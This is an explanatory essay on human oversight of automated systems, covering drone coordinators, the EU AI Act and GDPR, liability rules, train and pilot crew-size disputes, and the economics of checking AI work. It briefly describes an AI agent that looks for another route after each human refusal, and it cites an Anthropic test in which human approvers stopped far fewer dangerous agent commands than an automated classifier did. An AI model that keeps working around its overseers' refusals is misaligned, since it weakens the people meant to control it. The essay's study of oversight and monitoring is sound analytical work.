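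A person's formal role can be a poor guide to how effective their oversight is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how much a person's answers can change the outcome. It models them using oracle machines, theoretical computers that can pause and query an outside source, in this case the person. In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the program. In an endpoint action, the program queries the person once and adopts the answer as its result. In an involved interaction, it can query the person any number of times, and each answer can change what it does next.

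A route planner could work in any of the three ways. It could offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask a series of questions about the trip and end up suggesting the train.

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, though it also makes the program's behavior harder to predict. A coordinator who can only land or hold drones is doing something close to trivial monitoring. The developer's interaction is involved, because the agent looks for another way after each refusal. But Anthropic's testers did badly in the involved role, and a coordinator with a single button and a clear signal for when to press it might well do better.

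Sterz and colleagues also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility. So a company that denies its overseers authority, information or a manageable workload also weakens its grounds for blaming them.

### Control without anyone watching

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than a single overseer. They had autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They argue that people can control a system that nobody is watching if it meets two conditions.

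"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" sets two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts their own moral responsibility for its effects.

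The second Tolleson flight failed on tracking. Everyone at Amazon had a strong reason not to send a drone down a route where another had just disappeared, but neither the software nor the staff acted on that reason in time. A hold rule in the dispatch software would have prevented this without anyone on duty having to act.

Tracing is harder to judge. The engineers presumably understood the software but didn't know about that morning's building sites. A coordinator might know the local area but have only a few hours' experience with the drone. The proposed drone rule makes the operations supervisor responsible for everything, but a company can appoint someone to that role without giving them the necessary understanding.

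AI agents are harder still, because even their developers can't fully explain why a model chose a particular command, and users often don't know what an agent will do. The lack of an explanation may not matter much by itself. A pilot who knows fairly well what an aircraft will do can be responsible for it without knowing how the engine's alloys were made.

The account suits large fleets better than the four conditions do, because software can respond to good reasons thousands of times a day. Its weakness is that it is hard to decide whose reasons should count. A delivery route might suit the company and its customers but ignore the people who live under it.

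### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act has its own answer for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The text of the law's human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to:

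- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the uses in which someone is most likely to lose their freedom because of a false match.

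None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) attributes much of the delay to late technical standards, which are meant to turn the article's general wording into concrete requirements.

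It seems possible to do everything Article 14 lists and still leave most of a system's decisions unreviewed. A recruiter whose software rejects 400 applicants a day, for example, can understand the software's limits, interpret its scores, reverse any rejection and switch it off. But if reading an application properly takes 10 minutes, the recruiter can read only 48 of the rejected applications in an eight-hour day, or 12%, which leaves 352 unread.

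This is possible because the article concerns what the design enables, not how many errors anyone catches. A court could still decide that such oversight isn't "effective", the word in the article's opening paragraph. Sterz and colleagues expect defining "effective" to be a key task for the courts. They also find gaps in the list, which doesn't mention the system's inputs, for example. The recruiter might understand a score perfectly and not know that the software misread the applicant's employment dates.

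The article doesn't fit AI agents well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes people can follow a system's behavior as it happens and can stop or reverse it. An automatic shutdown needs someone to specify its triggers in advance, which is difficult for an agent in a new situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which no longer exists once an agent has sent an email. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class.

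Gardhouse and colleagues find another gap between the developer and the company that uses the system. The developer has to design oversight measures or specify them in the instructions. The company has to assign oversight to competent people with training and authority, but the law doesn't clearly require it to set up the more complex measures.

The recital that explains the article offers a more workable approach. Oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*. A dispatch rule that holds the next drone would be one such limit. A developer could use such limits to meet much of the article's purpose and leave the cases that need judgment to people.

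### What Article 22 requires

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). A refused loan can qualify, but a drone's choice of route normally would not.

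The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK has since written this point into its own version of the law, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed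 off another way around the article by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

No rule specifies how much human involvement is enough. A company could offer evidence of involvement by planting some plainly wrong decisions and showing how many its reviewers reversed. A reviewer who confirmed nearly all of them would be hard to describe as meaningfully involved.

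A right to contest decisions is far easier to honor than a duty to check every one. If 5% of the recruiter's 400 rejected applicants objected, reviewing those 20 cases would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The applicants would also supply facts the recruiter lacks, such as the correct employment dates, which would help the reviewer understand each case at no cost to the company. But people who don't know that software rejected them, or why, are unlikely to object.

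This article may change too, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the change. The member states settled their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, notes that they will now negotiate with the Commission and the European Parliament, so the existing article remains law for now.

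### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do more harm than good. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world that rely on human oversight of algorithms in government. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
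2. People can't reliably do this. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones.
3. The condition therefore leaves in place the risks that were the reason for it.
4. But it makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend.
5. When a tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who should have caught it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

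People can sometimes oversee automated systems effectively. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of staff who used a risk score to screen calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow those. They had independent information about the case, which Anthropic's testers mostly lacked.

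Some oversight failures also come from heavy workloads. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A company could fix that by hiring more people, which wouldn't work if the problem were entirely psychological.

Green can accept both points, because an agency that showed its overseers caught errors would pass the test. The remaining dispute is about what to assume before anyone has checked. Green seems right about this, because approving commands looks easy and few people would have guessed how badly the testers would do.

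Whether oversight rules legitimize bad algorithms depends on what agencies would do without the rules. Some agencies might drop a tool they could no longer defend, while others might keep using it without human oversight, which could be worse for the people it affects. There is little direct evidence either way.

Public review also can't replace people on duty. A review board could have asked Amazon months in advance what happens when a drone stops sending data, but it could not have noticed a crane going up at half past seven. Software that changes every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year, so a board would probably have to approve a range of changes in advance. And private companies have no voters to consult. The outside audits that Illinois will require are a partial substitute, but the auditor reports on a system already in use and can't refuse permission.

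### What happens when people can override

If Green is right about human ability, letting people overrule an accurate algorithm should often make its results worse. The best summary of the evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

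The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The difficulty may be knowing when to defer to the AI. Someone who is good at a task can usually tell when the AI is wrong, while someone who is worse than the AI often overrides correct answers. Combining people and AI also lowered performance on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, but not on creating things, such as text.

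An online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, also from 2024, shows how this happens. Participants could let an algorithm make an estimate for them or adjust its recommendation first. More of them were willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to step in when its recommendations were worst, and their changes reduced accuracy overall. Chiodo and colleagues cite the study as a warning that a human in the loop can increase trust in a system without improving it.

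These experiments mostly measure average performance on tasks with plenty of errors. They reveal less about an overseer whose job is to prevent one disaster a year. They also mostly cover older AI systems, although better AI should make the problem worse, since the AI will outperform the person more often.

Much depends on who has the last word. Anthropic's August test makes it possible to compare the options, if we assume that each tester would have made the same decision under any arrangement:

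| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 937 |
| The person, who can overrule the classifier | 143 |
| Either one can block | 943 |

The assumption is unfair to the testers in the middle row, who never saw the classifier's verdicts, since a warning would surely have made some of them refuse. But the gap is so large that even a big improvement would leave them far behind. A person who can only add blocks can't let through anything the classifier has caught, so the only risk is that they wrongly stop good actions. If that person can also cancel blocks, they can let through most of what the classifier caught.

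Restricting the choices can also help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the AI proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks this works better than either the AI or the person alone, because people are asked only when the AI is unsure, and they can't pick an answer it has already ruled out.

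### The moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that much of the public discussion was about the television show Vasquez was streaming at the time.

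The NTSB also found several problems with the car and with how Uber tested it. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving, and had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

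Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days. A year later, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

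The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Vasquez had a working brake and a view of the road, so causal power and epistemic access were both available to her. Htin attributes her phone use to the vigilance decrement, which seems too generous. Fading attention explains why a person looking at the road might react late, but picking up a phone is also a choice.

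The choice was predictable, however, because Uber had given one person a long, dull watch over a car that usually drove itself. The NTSB criticized the company for having no adequate way to deal with the complacency this produces. An operator who is partly at fault still serves as a crumple zone if they take more than their share of the blame. Uber paid the family and suspended its tests, but the only person convicted was the operator, who had no say in the software, the braking or the size of the crew.

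The same thing could happen to a flight coordinator. Suppose the second Tolleson drone had killed a worker at the building site. The flight record in the proposed American rule would give a prosecutor the coordinator's name, but very little that could help the coordinator's defense.

Sometimes overseers risk blame whether they follow the system or overrule it. Htin describes social workers who use algorithms to assess risks to children. If they overrule the algorithm and a child comes to harm, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for the discrimination.

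### Who should pay

Criminal courts have to look for a guilty person, but civil liability can fall on companies. The main choice there is between negligence, where a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, where the maker of a defective product pays regardless of fault.

American courts sometimes express reasonable care as a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

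B < P × L

Suppose that when a drone stops sending data, holding the next one costs the company $300 in late parcels, and that not holding it carries a 1% chance of a second crash, which would do $100,000 of damage on average. The expected loss from not holding it is $1,000, which is more than the $300 cost of the hold, so a company that doesn't hold its drones is negligent.

Human approval can fail the same test. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, having people check every command in addition to the classifier would take nearly 280 hours for each additional dangerous command they stopped. At $50 an hour, that is about $14,000. A company that skipped these checks would be negligent only if the commands the checks would have stopped did more than $14,000 of damage on average. Deleting a hospital's records would do that much damage, unlike deleting a test file.

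Htin points out that the formula fails when nobody can estimate its terms. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumors too faint for a doctor to see, the burden of having a doctor check each result is practically infinite. A court might then excuse everyone, or infer from the injury that somebody must have been careless.

Htin proposes replacing the vague duty to watch with specific duties for companies. The company using the system would have to design the human role around what people can do, including by training them on the system's failures. The developer would have to show that it followed a recognized safety standard, and a court would presume negligence if it couldn't. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures. This reflects an old principle in the economics of law, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For example, a developer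 can usually add a warning for less than its absence would cost thousands of customers.

Strict liability would go further by making developers pay for injuries even when nobody was careless. Htin opposes it, arguing that it taxes innovation and suits static products better than software that keeps changing. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the injuries cost the same under either rule and victims would otherwise bear that cost. Strict liability also spares victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a company whose logs they can't see.

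One drawback of negligence is that if following a recognized standard is a defense, as Htin proposes, a developer with perfect paperwork can avoid paying when its system fails. The Illinois audits have a similar weakness, because companies write the frameworks they have to follow. Htin answers that the standards would be widely recognized, so a single company couldn't rewrite them to suit itself.

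The EU has moved toward strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Htin, a court must presume that the product caused the harm if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs, which gives companies a reason to keep good ones.

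Putting liability mainly on the developer also has a drawback. The company using the system decides how many drones each coordinator watches, how long the shifts are and whether anyone may stop a departure. If it never paid for accidents, it would have little reason to spend money on any of these. Each company should pay for harm caused by its own decisions, and the victim should be able to claim from either and leave them to settle the shares. Where one company makes and operates the machine, as Amazon does, liability doesn't need to be divided.

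Employees on shift should rarely be punished when oversight fails. The threat of punishment might discourage them from looking at their phones, but it can't help them notice a crane that isn't on the screen.

### A veto that costs accuracy

Suppose an AI system decides better than the people who can overrule it. There are still reasons to let them.

Human oversight can insure against a common-cause error, in which one fault makes many decisions wrong. Suppose a bank's software decides 100,000 loan applications a year, and staff overrides add a net 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Once in ten years, a faulty update would wrongly reject 40,000 people, but staff notice and stop it after 2,000. Over the decade, staff add 10,000 errors through overrides and prevent 38,000 by stopping the faulty update.

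This is a better argument for letting staff stop the software than for letting them change individual decisions. If staff could halt it when something looked badly wrong, but couldn't change individual decisions, the bank would get the same protection without most of the 10,000 errors. People who can't judge a single case well may still notice that the software has turned down half the morning's applicants with good records.

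A second reason applies to individual decisions. Software is accurate only at a particular task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, and it may have no way to take into account that an applicant missed payments during cancer treatment. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people judge unusual cases and social norms better than AI does. Even if they don't, many people think that someone about to lose a home or a benefit is owed a hearing by a person who can change the outcome. On that view, the right to contest a decision, like the right to a lawyer, doesn't depend on whether it makes decisions more accurate.

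The veto also keeps the decision to automate reversible. A bank that has dismissed everyone who could assess a loan can't easily return to human decisions if it later finds that the software has been optimizing for the wrong goal.

However, a wrong veto usually harms people other than those who wanted it. If software detects cancers more reliably than a doctor, a doctor who overrules it will sometimes send a sick patient home. A prejudiced overseer can also use a veto to do harm. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and marks down the applicants of color whom the software had ranked highly.

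A one-way veto avoids much of the problem. The doctor could order a biopsy that the software had classed as unnecessary, but would need a second opinion to cancel one it had recommended. The admissions officer could send a rejected applicant's file for another look but could not reject someone alone. The first rule would lead to some unnecessary biopsies and the second to extra reading, and the hospital or university could measure these and decide whether to accept them.

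The safe choice isn't always obvious, though, because stopping a machine can also cause harm. Waymo's stationary cars blocked fire crews during the San Francisco blackout, and an order to land every drone at once could injure people below. Before a company gives anyone a veto, it has to work out what the machine will do after the person uses it.

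## Whether automation needs human supervisory jobs

A veto is useful only if a company employs someone to use it. Several kinds of supervisory job already exist, and unions and some regulators want the law to require them.

### The jobs and how their numbers grow

| Job | What the person decides | What prepares them for it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight coordinator for delivery drones | Whether to land a drone or hold the next one | Five supervised hours on the model, under the proposed US rule |
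| Remote assistant for robotaxis | What to advise a car that is unsure | A driver's license, plus whatever training the company gives |
| Reviewer of an AI agent's work | Whether to accept, correct or reject it | Usually experience of doing the same work |
| Incident investigator | What caused a failure and what should change | Experience with similar machines |
| Auditor | Whether a company's records and controls are reliable | Independence, and enough expertise to recognize a failure |

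Twice as many drone flights require about twice as many coordinators, unless each coordinator handles more drones. An auditor's sample doesn't have to grow with the fleet. Investigators' workload depends on the number of accidents.

Staffing one seat around the clock takes just over four people each working 40 hours a week, so Waymo's 70 remote assistant seats amount to roughly 300 jobs.

The proposed drone rule would make some of these jobs compulsory. A company with a certificate would need an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, but the FAA fact sheet doesn't specify a number of drones per coordinator. FAA staff would evaluate case by case any proposal to fly several drones, so the number of coordinators a company needed would depend on what the FAA accepted.

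### The argument for a legal minimum

The argument for requiring companies to employ a certain number of supervisors has four steps:

1. Automated systems make mistakes.
2. People can catch enough of those mistakes to matter.
3. Companies will employ too few of these people, because others bear part of the harm.
4. The law should therefore set a minimum.

Few people dispute the first step, but the second depends on the job. Judging by Anthropic's August test, a law requiring people to approve every command an agent issues, on top of an automated checker, would create many jobs but prevent little harm.

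People may be more useful when they can do things that the machine can't. Two long transport disputes, over train crews and airline pilots, provide some evidence.

### Two people on a train

American trains had a crew of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Today the two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with unusual problems. More railroads have recently begun to run trains with one person.

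In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, proposed requiring at least two crew members in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. After a court overturned that decision, the FRA issued a rule on crew size in April 2024.

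The rule has several exceptions. The largest railroads can run a train with one person if they convince the FRA that this would be "as safe or safer" than using two. Smaller railroads only have to notify the agency and adopt some safety procedures, as long as the train carries no hazardous materials. Those that had already used one-person crews for at least two years can continue even with hazardous materials.

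Six railroads and two trade associations sued. They lost by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, in the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The opinion lists the FRA's main reasons for the rule:

- Some trains are now nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022.
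- Research on how crews work raised concerns about leaving one person to do everything.
- Positive train control, which automatically prevents some collisions and derailments, is new, sometimes fails, and leaves out eight safety tasks that conductors do.
- Railroad workers and others described cases in which a second person had prevented harm.

The rise in accidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because most trains in those years had at least two people on board, so most of the increase probably happened with the kind of crew the rule protects. In her dissent, Judge Elizabeth Branch objected that the FRA had not linked these accidents to crew size or train length.

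The workers' accounts are more convincing about what a second person can do. One former engineer saw a small child on the track and sounded the horn and bell, without effect. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine to warn the child, and the engineer credited the conductor with saving the child's life. Others described how conductors help reopen road crossings blocked by a stopped train, in one case for an ambulance.

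These accounts can't show how often a conductor makes a difference, because people rarely write to a regulator about uneventful trips. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 comments supported the rule, but people who worry about their safety or their jobs are more likely to comment.

The railroads objected mainly that the FRA had no data showing that one-person crews are less safe. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* makes the same argument and adds that one-person crews have been operating safely. In 2016, the NTSB had recommended that the FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab during each accident. Those records would have helped settle the question.

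Better records might still not have been enough. Disasters like Lac-Mégantic are so rare that one-person trains could run for many years without one and still be more dangerous than two-person trains. The Eleventh Circuit majority made a similar point, quoting an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". Under the deferential standard that courts apply to regulators, the court asked only whether the FRA's reasoning was reasonable, so it did not decide whether two people are safer than one.

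Both sides also have money at stake. The railroads' trade association calls the rule an "overreach" into a subject for collective bargaining, according to Trains' *Regulatory News Wire top stories of 2024, No. 9* (2024). The union leader Greg Regan replied that crew size "is fundamentally a safety issue". BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, wants permanent protection for both jobs. Bargaining is a sensible way to settle pay and workload, but the people who live beside the tracks take no part in it.

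### One pilot awake and one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that long-haul airliners cruise with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. Airlines could then carry fewer pilots. European rules require two pilots on commercial jets, so the manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned a study.

It concluded that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with today's cockpits, the arrangement would be as safe as two-pilot flying. The main problems were the difficulty of detecting that the lone pilot was incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physical needs such as going to the toilet.

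Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, explain why a sleeping pilot is a limited backup. Under the proposals, one pilot would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time while the other rests. Under current guidance, a pilot can nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.

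In simulator tests, crews found it hard to work as a team again after an emergency woke the second pilot. The tests did not show that grogginess made them perform worse, but few pilots took part. In another simulator experiment, most pilots had trouble leaving the second pilot alone for the full recovery period, and several said a fixed period was unrealistic.

Rutten and colleagues couldn't estimate how well the systems that would help pilots hand over to each other would work, because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. The study therefore shows that the case for one pilot is incomplete, but it doesn't prove that one pilot is less safe. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on normal two-pilot flights first. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes this to mean that the idea has stalled for now, according to FLYER's *EASA report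 undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

The sleeping pilot resembles a supervisor on call for a fleet of machines. Both count as staff, but neither can help with an emergency that is over before they are ready to act. A rule that sets a minimum number of people but no response time could be met even when nobody can respond in time.

### Whether companies would employ too few

The third step of the argument is about money. Suppose a flight coordinator costs a company $40 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. The table shows the cost per flight, and how many coordinators Amazon would need for its goal of 500 million deliveries a year:

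| Flights per coordinator per hour | Cost per flight | Coordinators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10.00 | 62,500 |
| 20 | $2.00 | 12,500 |
| 100 | $0.40 | 2,500 |
| 200 | $0.20 | 1,250 |

A company that handled four flights an hour per coordinator could hardly compete with one that handled 200, because each parcel would cost it $9.80 more. Going from 100 flights an hour to 200 saves only 20 cents a parcel, but a company that delivers 500 million parcels a year would still have a strong reason to do it, because it would save $100 million a year.

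If each flight lasts 15 minutes, 200 flights an hour puts 50 drones in the air at once, which is enough to cause five-minute waits in the earlier queueing example.

The table also shows why supervisory jobs are unlikely to replace the jobs that automation removes. If a van driver delivers 20 parcels an hour and a coordinator handles 200 flights an hour, delivering 500 million parcels takes 12,500 drivers but only 1,250 coordinators.

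Cutting supervisors can be justified, because supervision can cost more than the harm it prevents. But a company that pays for only part of the harm may cut too many. Suppose a crash does $100,000 of damage, of which the company pays $40,000, and having each supervisor handle 100 flights an hour instead of 200 costs an extra 20 cents per flight. The extra supervision is worthwhile for society if it prevents at least one crash in every 500,000 flights, but it saves the company money only if it prevents at least one in every 200,000. If it prevents one in every 300,000, the company will cut the jobs even though the public would be better off with them.

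In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect unchecked work to become common as AI agents take on more tasks. In their model, a company skips the checks when its own expected loss from a failure is smaller than the cost of checking. They are especially worried about faults that are discovered only after the company has been paid, such as a hidden vulnerability in software that passes every test.

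Companies also have their own reasons to supervise their machines. They can lose customers and their permission to operate after a serious crash, and Amazon added human checks after the Tolleson crashes. If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would also have a reason to employ the right number of people, even without a staffing rule. Liability works less well when victims can't trace the harm to the company, when nobody puts a price on the harm, as with a delayed ambulance, or when the company goes bankrupt before it can pay. The third step is therefore most convincing for rare disasters and for harm that is hard to trace.

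### What the law could require

Even if companies employ too few supervisors, a fixed minimum may not be the best remedy. Inspectors can check compliance by counting people, but the regulator who sets the number usually knows less than the company about how many crashes another coordinator would prevent. A limit of four flights an hour per coordinator would probably make drone delivery too expensive, while a limit of 200 might be too high to prevent overload. A company could also fill the required jobs with people who have no authority to stop anything.

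| Requirement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | Easy to enforce | Goes out of date as the machines change |
| A fixed number, unless the company shows that fewer would be as safe | Gives the company a reason to share its evidence | Equal safety is hard to prove when accidents are rare |
| A maximum response time | Measures something that matters in an emergency | A quick answer can be wrong |
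| Payment for all harm | Lets the company find the cheapest way to be safe | Works badly for disasters that bankrupt the company |

The train rule takes the second approach for the largest railroads, and EASA has treated the single-pilot proposal similarly. This seems the best starting point for a new technology that could do serious harm, because the companies that want to cut staff usually have most of the evidence. If aircraft manufacturers withhold the details of a safety system, airlines have to keep paying for the second pilot.

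The railroads could fairly reply that proving one-person crews equally safe is as hard for them as proving them less safe is for the FRA. The rule partly allows for this by accepting a risk assessment instead of accident statistics, and the agency normally has to decide within 120 days. A railroad that gets approval must send the FRA safety data from its one-person trains every year. Over time, this data should provide some of the evidence both sides lacked in 2024.

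For robotaxis and drones, a maximum response time is probably more useful than a staffing ratio. California already sets a 30-second limit for connecting emergency services to a robotaxi company. To meet that limit during a blackout, a company has to plan for the busiest hour rather than the average one, using more people, better software or fewer cars on the road. Regulators could check the quality of the answers separately by sending test requests.

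### Whether checking becomes the scarce work

Catalini and colleagues also make a broader claim, that checking work will become scarcer than doing it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of having a person check it depends on three things that change slowly:

cost of checking = wage × time until feedback / checker's experience

The cost of checking a result doubles if the result takes twice as long to prove right or wrong, and halves if the checker has twice the experience. Catalini and colleagues point out that people could check the output of the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, in seconds. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

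This is a theory, and the formula is assumed rather than measured. Some of the best recent evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 600 scientists. They reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

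Checking also used up part of the time saved. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. But a scientist who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of them checking would still gain more than five hours. So checking takes substantial time, but for most of these scientists it doesn't seem to cancel out the benefit. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

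Adding supervisors doesn't always fix a shortage of checking. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu explains that scientists in physical fields check a prediction by doing the experiment. A biologist with 50 plausible hypotheses may need more laboratory time or more technicians, while another person reading the AI's output would help only with choosing which hypotheses to test first. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as a problem for science funders.

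Human judgment still matters, and it seems to matter most in difficult work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request needed more expertise. This fits the idea that experienced checkers will be valuable, although these follow-ups don't show whether the scientists found real errors.

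### Where the next checkers will come from

People who can check difficult work have usually learned by doing easier versions of it. A young lawyer reads hundreds of routine contracts before anyone asks for an opinion on an unusual one. If AI handles the routine contracts, a firm still has senior lawyers to check its work, but may have nobody to replace them when they retire. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI.

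They describe how a society's stock of expertise changes with this equation, slightly simplified here:

change in expertise = δ × E^γ × (W + σS)^(1−γ) − d × current expertise

E is time spent on education, W is time spent on real work, and S is time spent on simulated practice. σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulated practice is. γ, also between 0 and 1, measures how much theory matters compared with practice. δ sets how quickly people learn, and d is the rate at which expertise disappears.

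Education and practice are multiplied together, so neither can fully replace the other. Suppose they matter equally (γ = 1/2). If AI takes over three-quarters of junior work and nothing replaces it, new expertise forms at half the previous rate. Universities would have to provide four times as much education to make up for this. If junior work and practice both fell to zero, no new expertise would form, however much education universities provided.

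The equation leaves out anything people learn from reviewing an AI's work, which may be too pessimistic. A junior who quickly finds out which answers were wrong probably learns something. But someone who only reviews may never understand why one approach fails and another works.

Catalini and colleagues mainly propose simulated practice. Pilots already train this way, and AI could make it cheaper in other fields. A trainee coordinator could face ten lost drones in an afternoon, when seeing that many on ordinary shifts might take years. But a simulator contains only the failures its designers thought of, and they might not have thought of a crane that goes up after the morning scan. Trainees would also lose income, because they would be "paying to practice", as Catalini and colleagues put it, instead of earning while they learn.

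Companies could instead reserve some real work for juniors. For example, a law firm could give them one contract in 20 to review without AI, then have a senior lawyer compare their review with the AI's. This would cost more than letting the AI do everything, but it would expose juniors to problems that no designer had planned and give the firm an independent check on the AI.

A company that trains juniors would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit, because a competitor could skip the training and hire them afterward. Supervision has the same problem. This is a case for public subsidies, or for requiring every company in a field to train some juniors.

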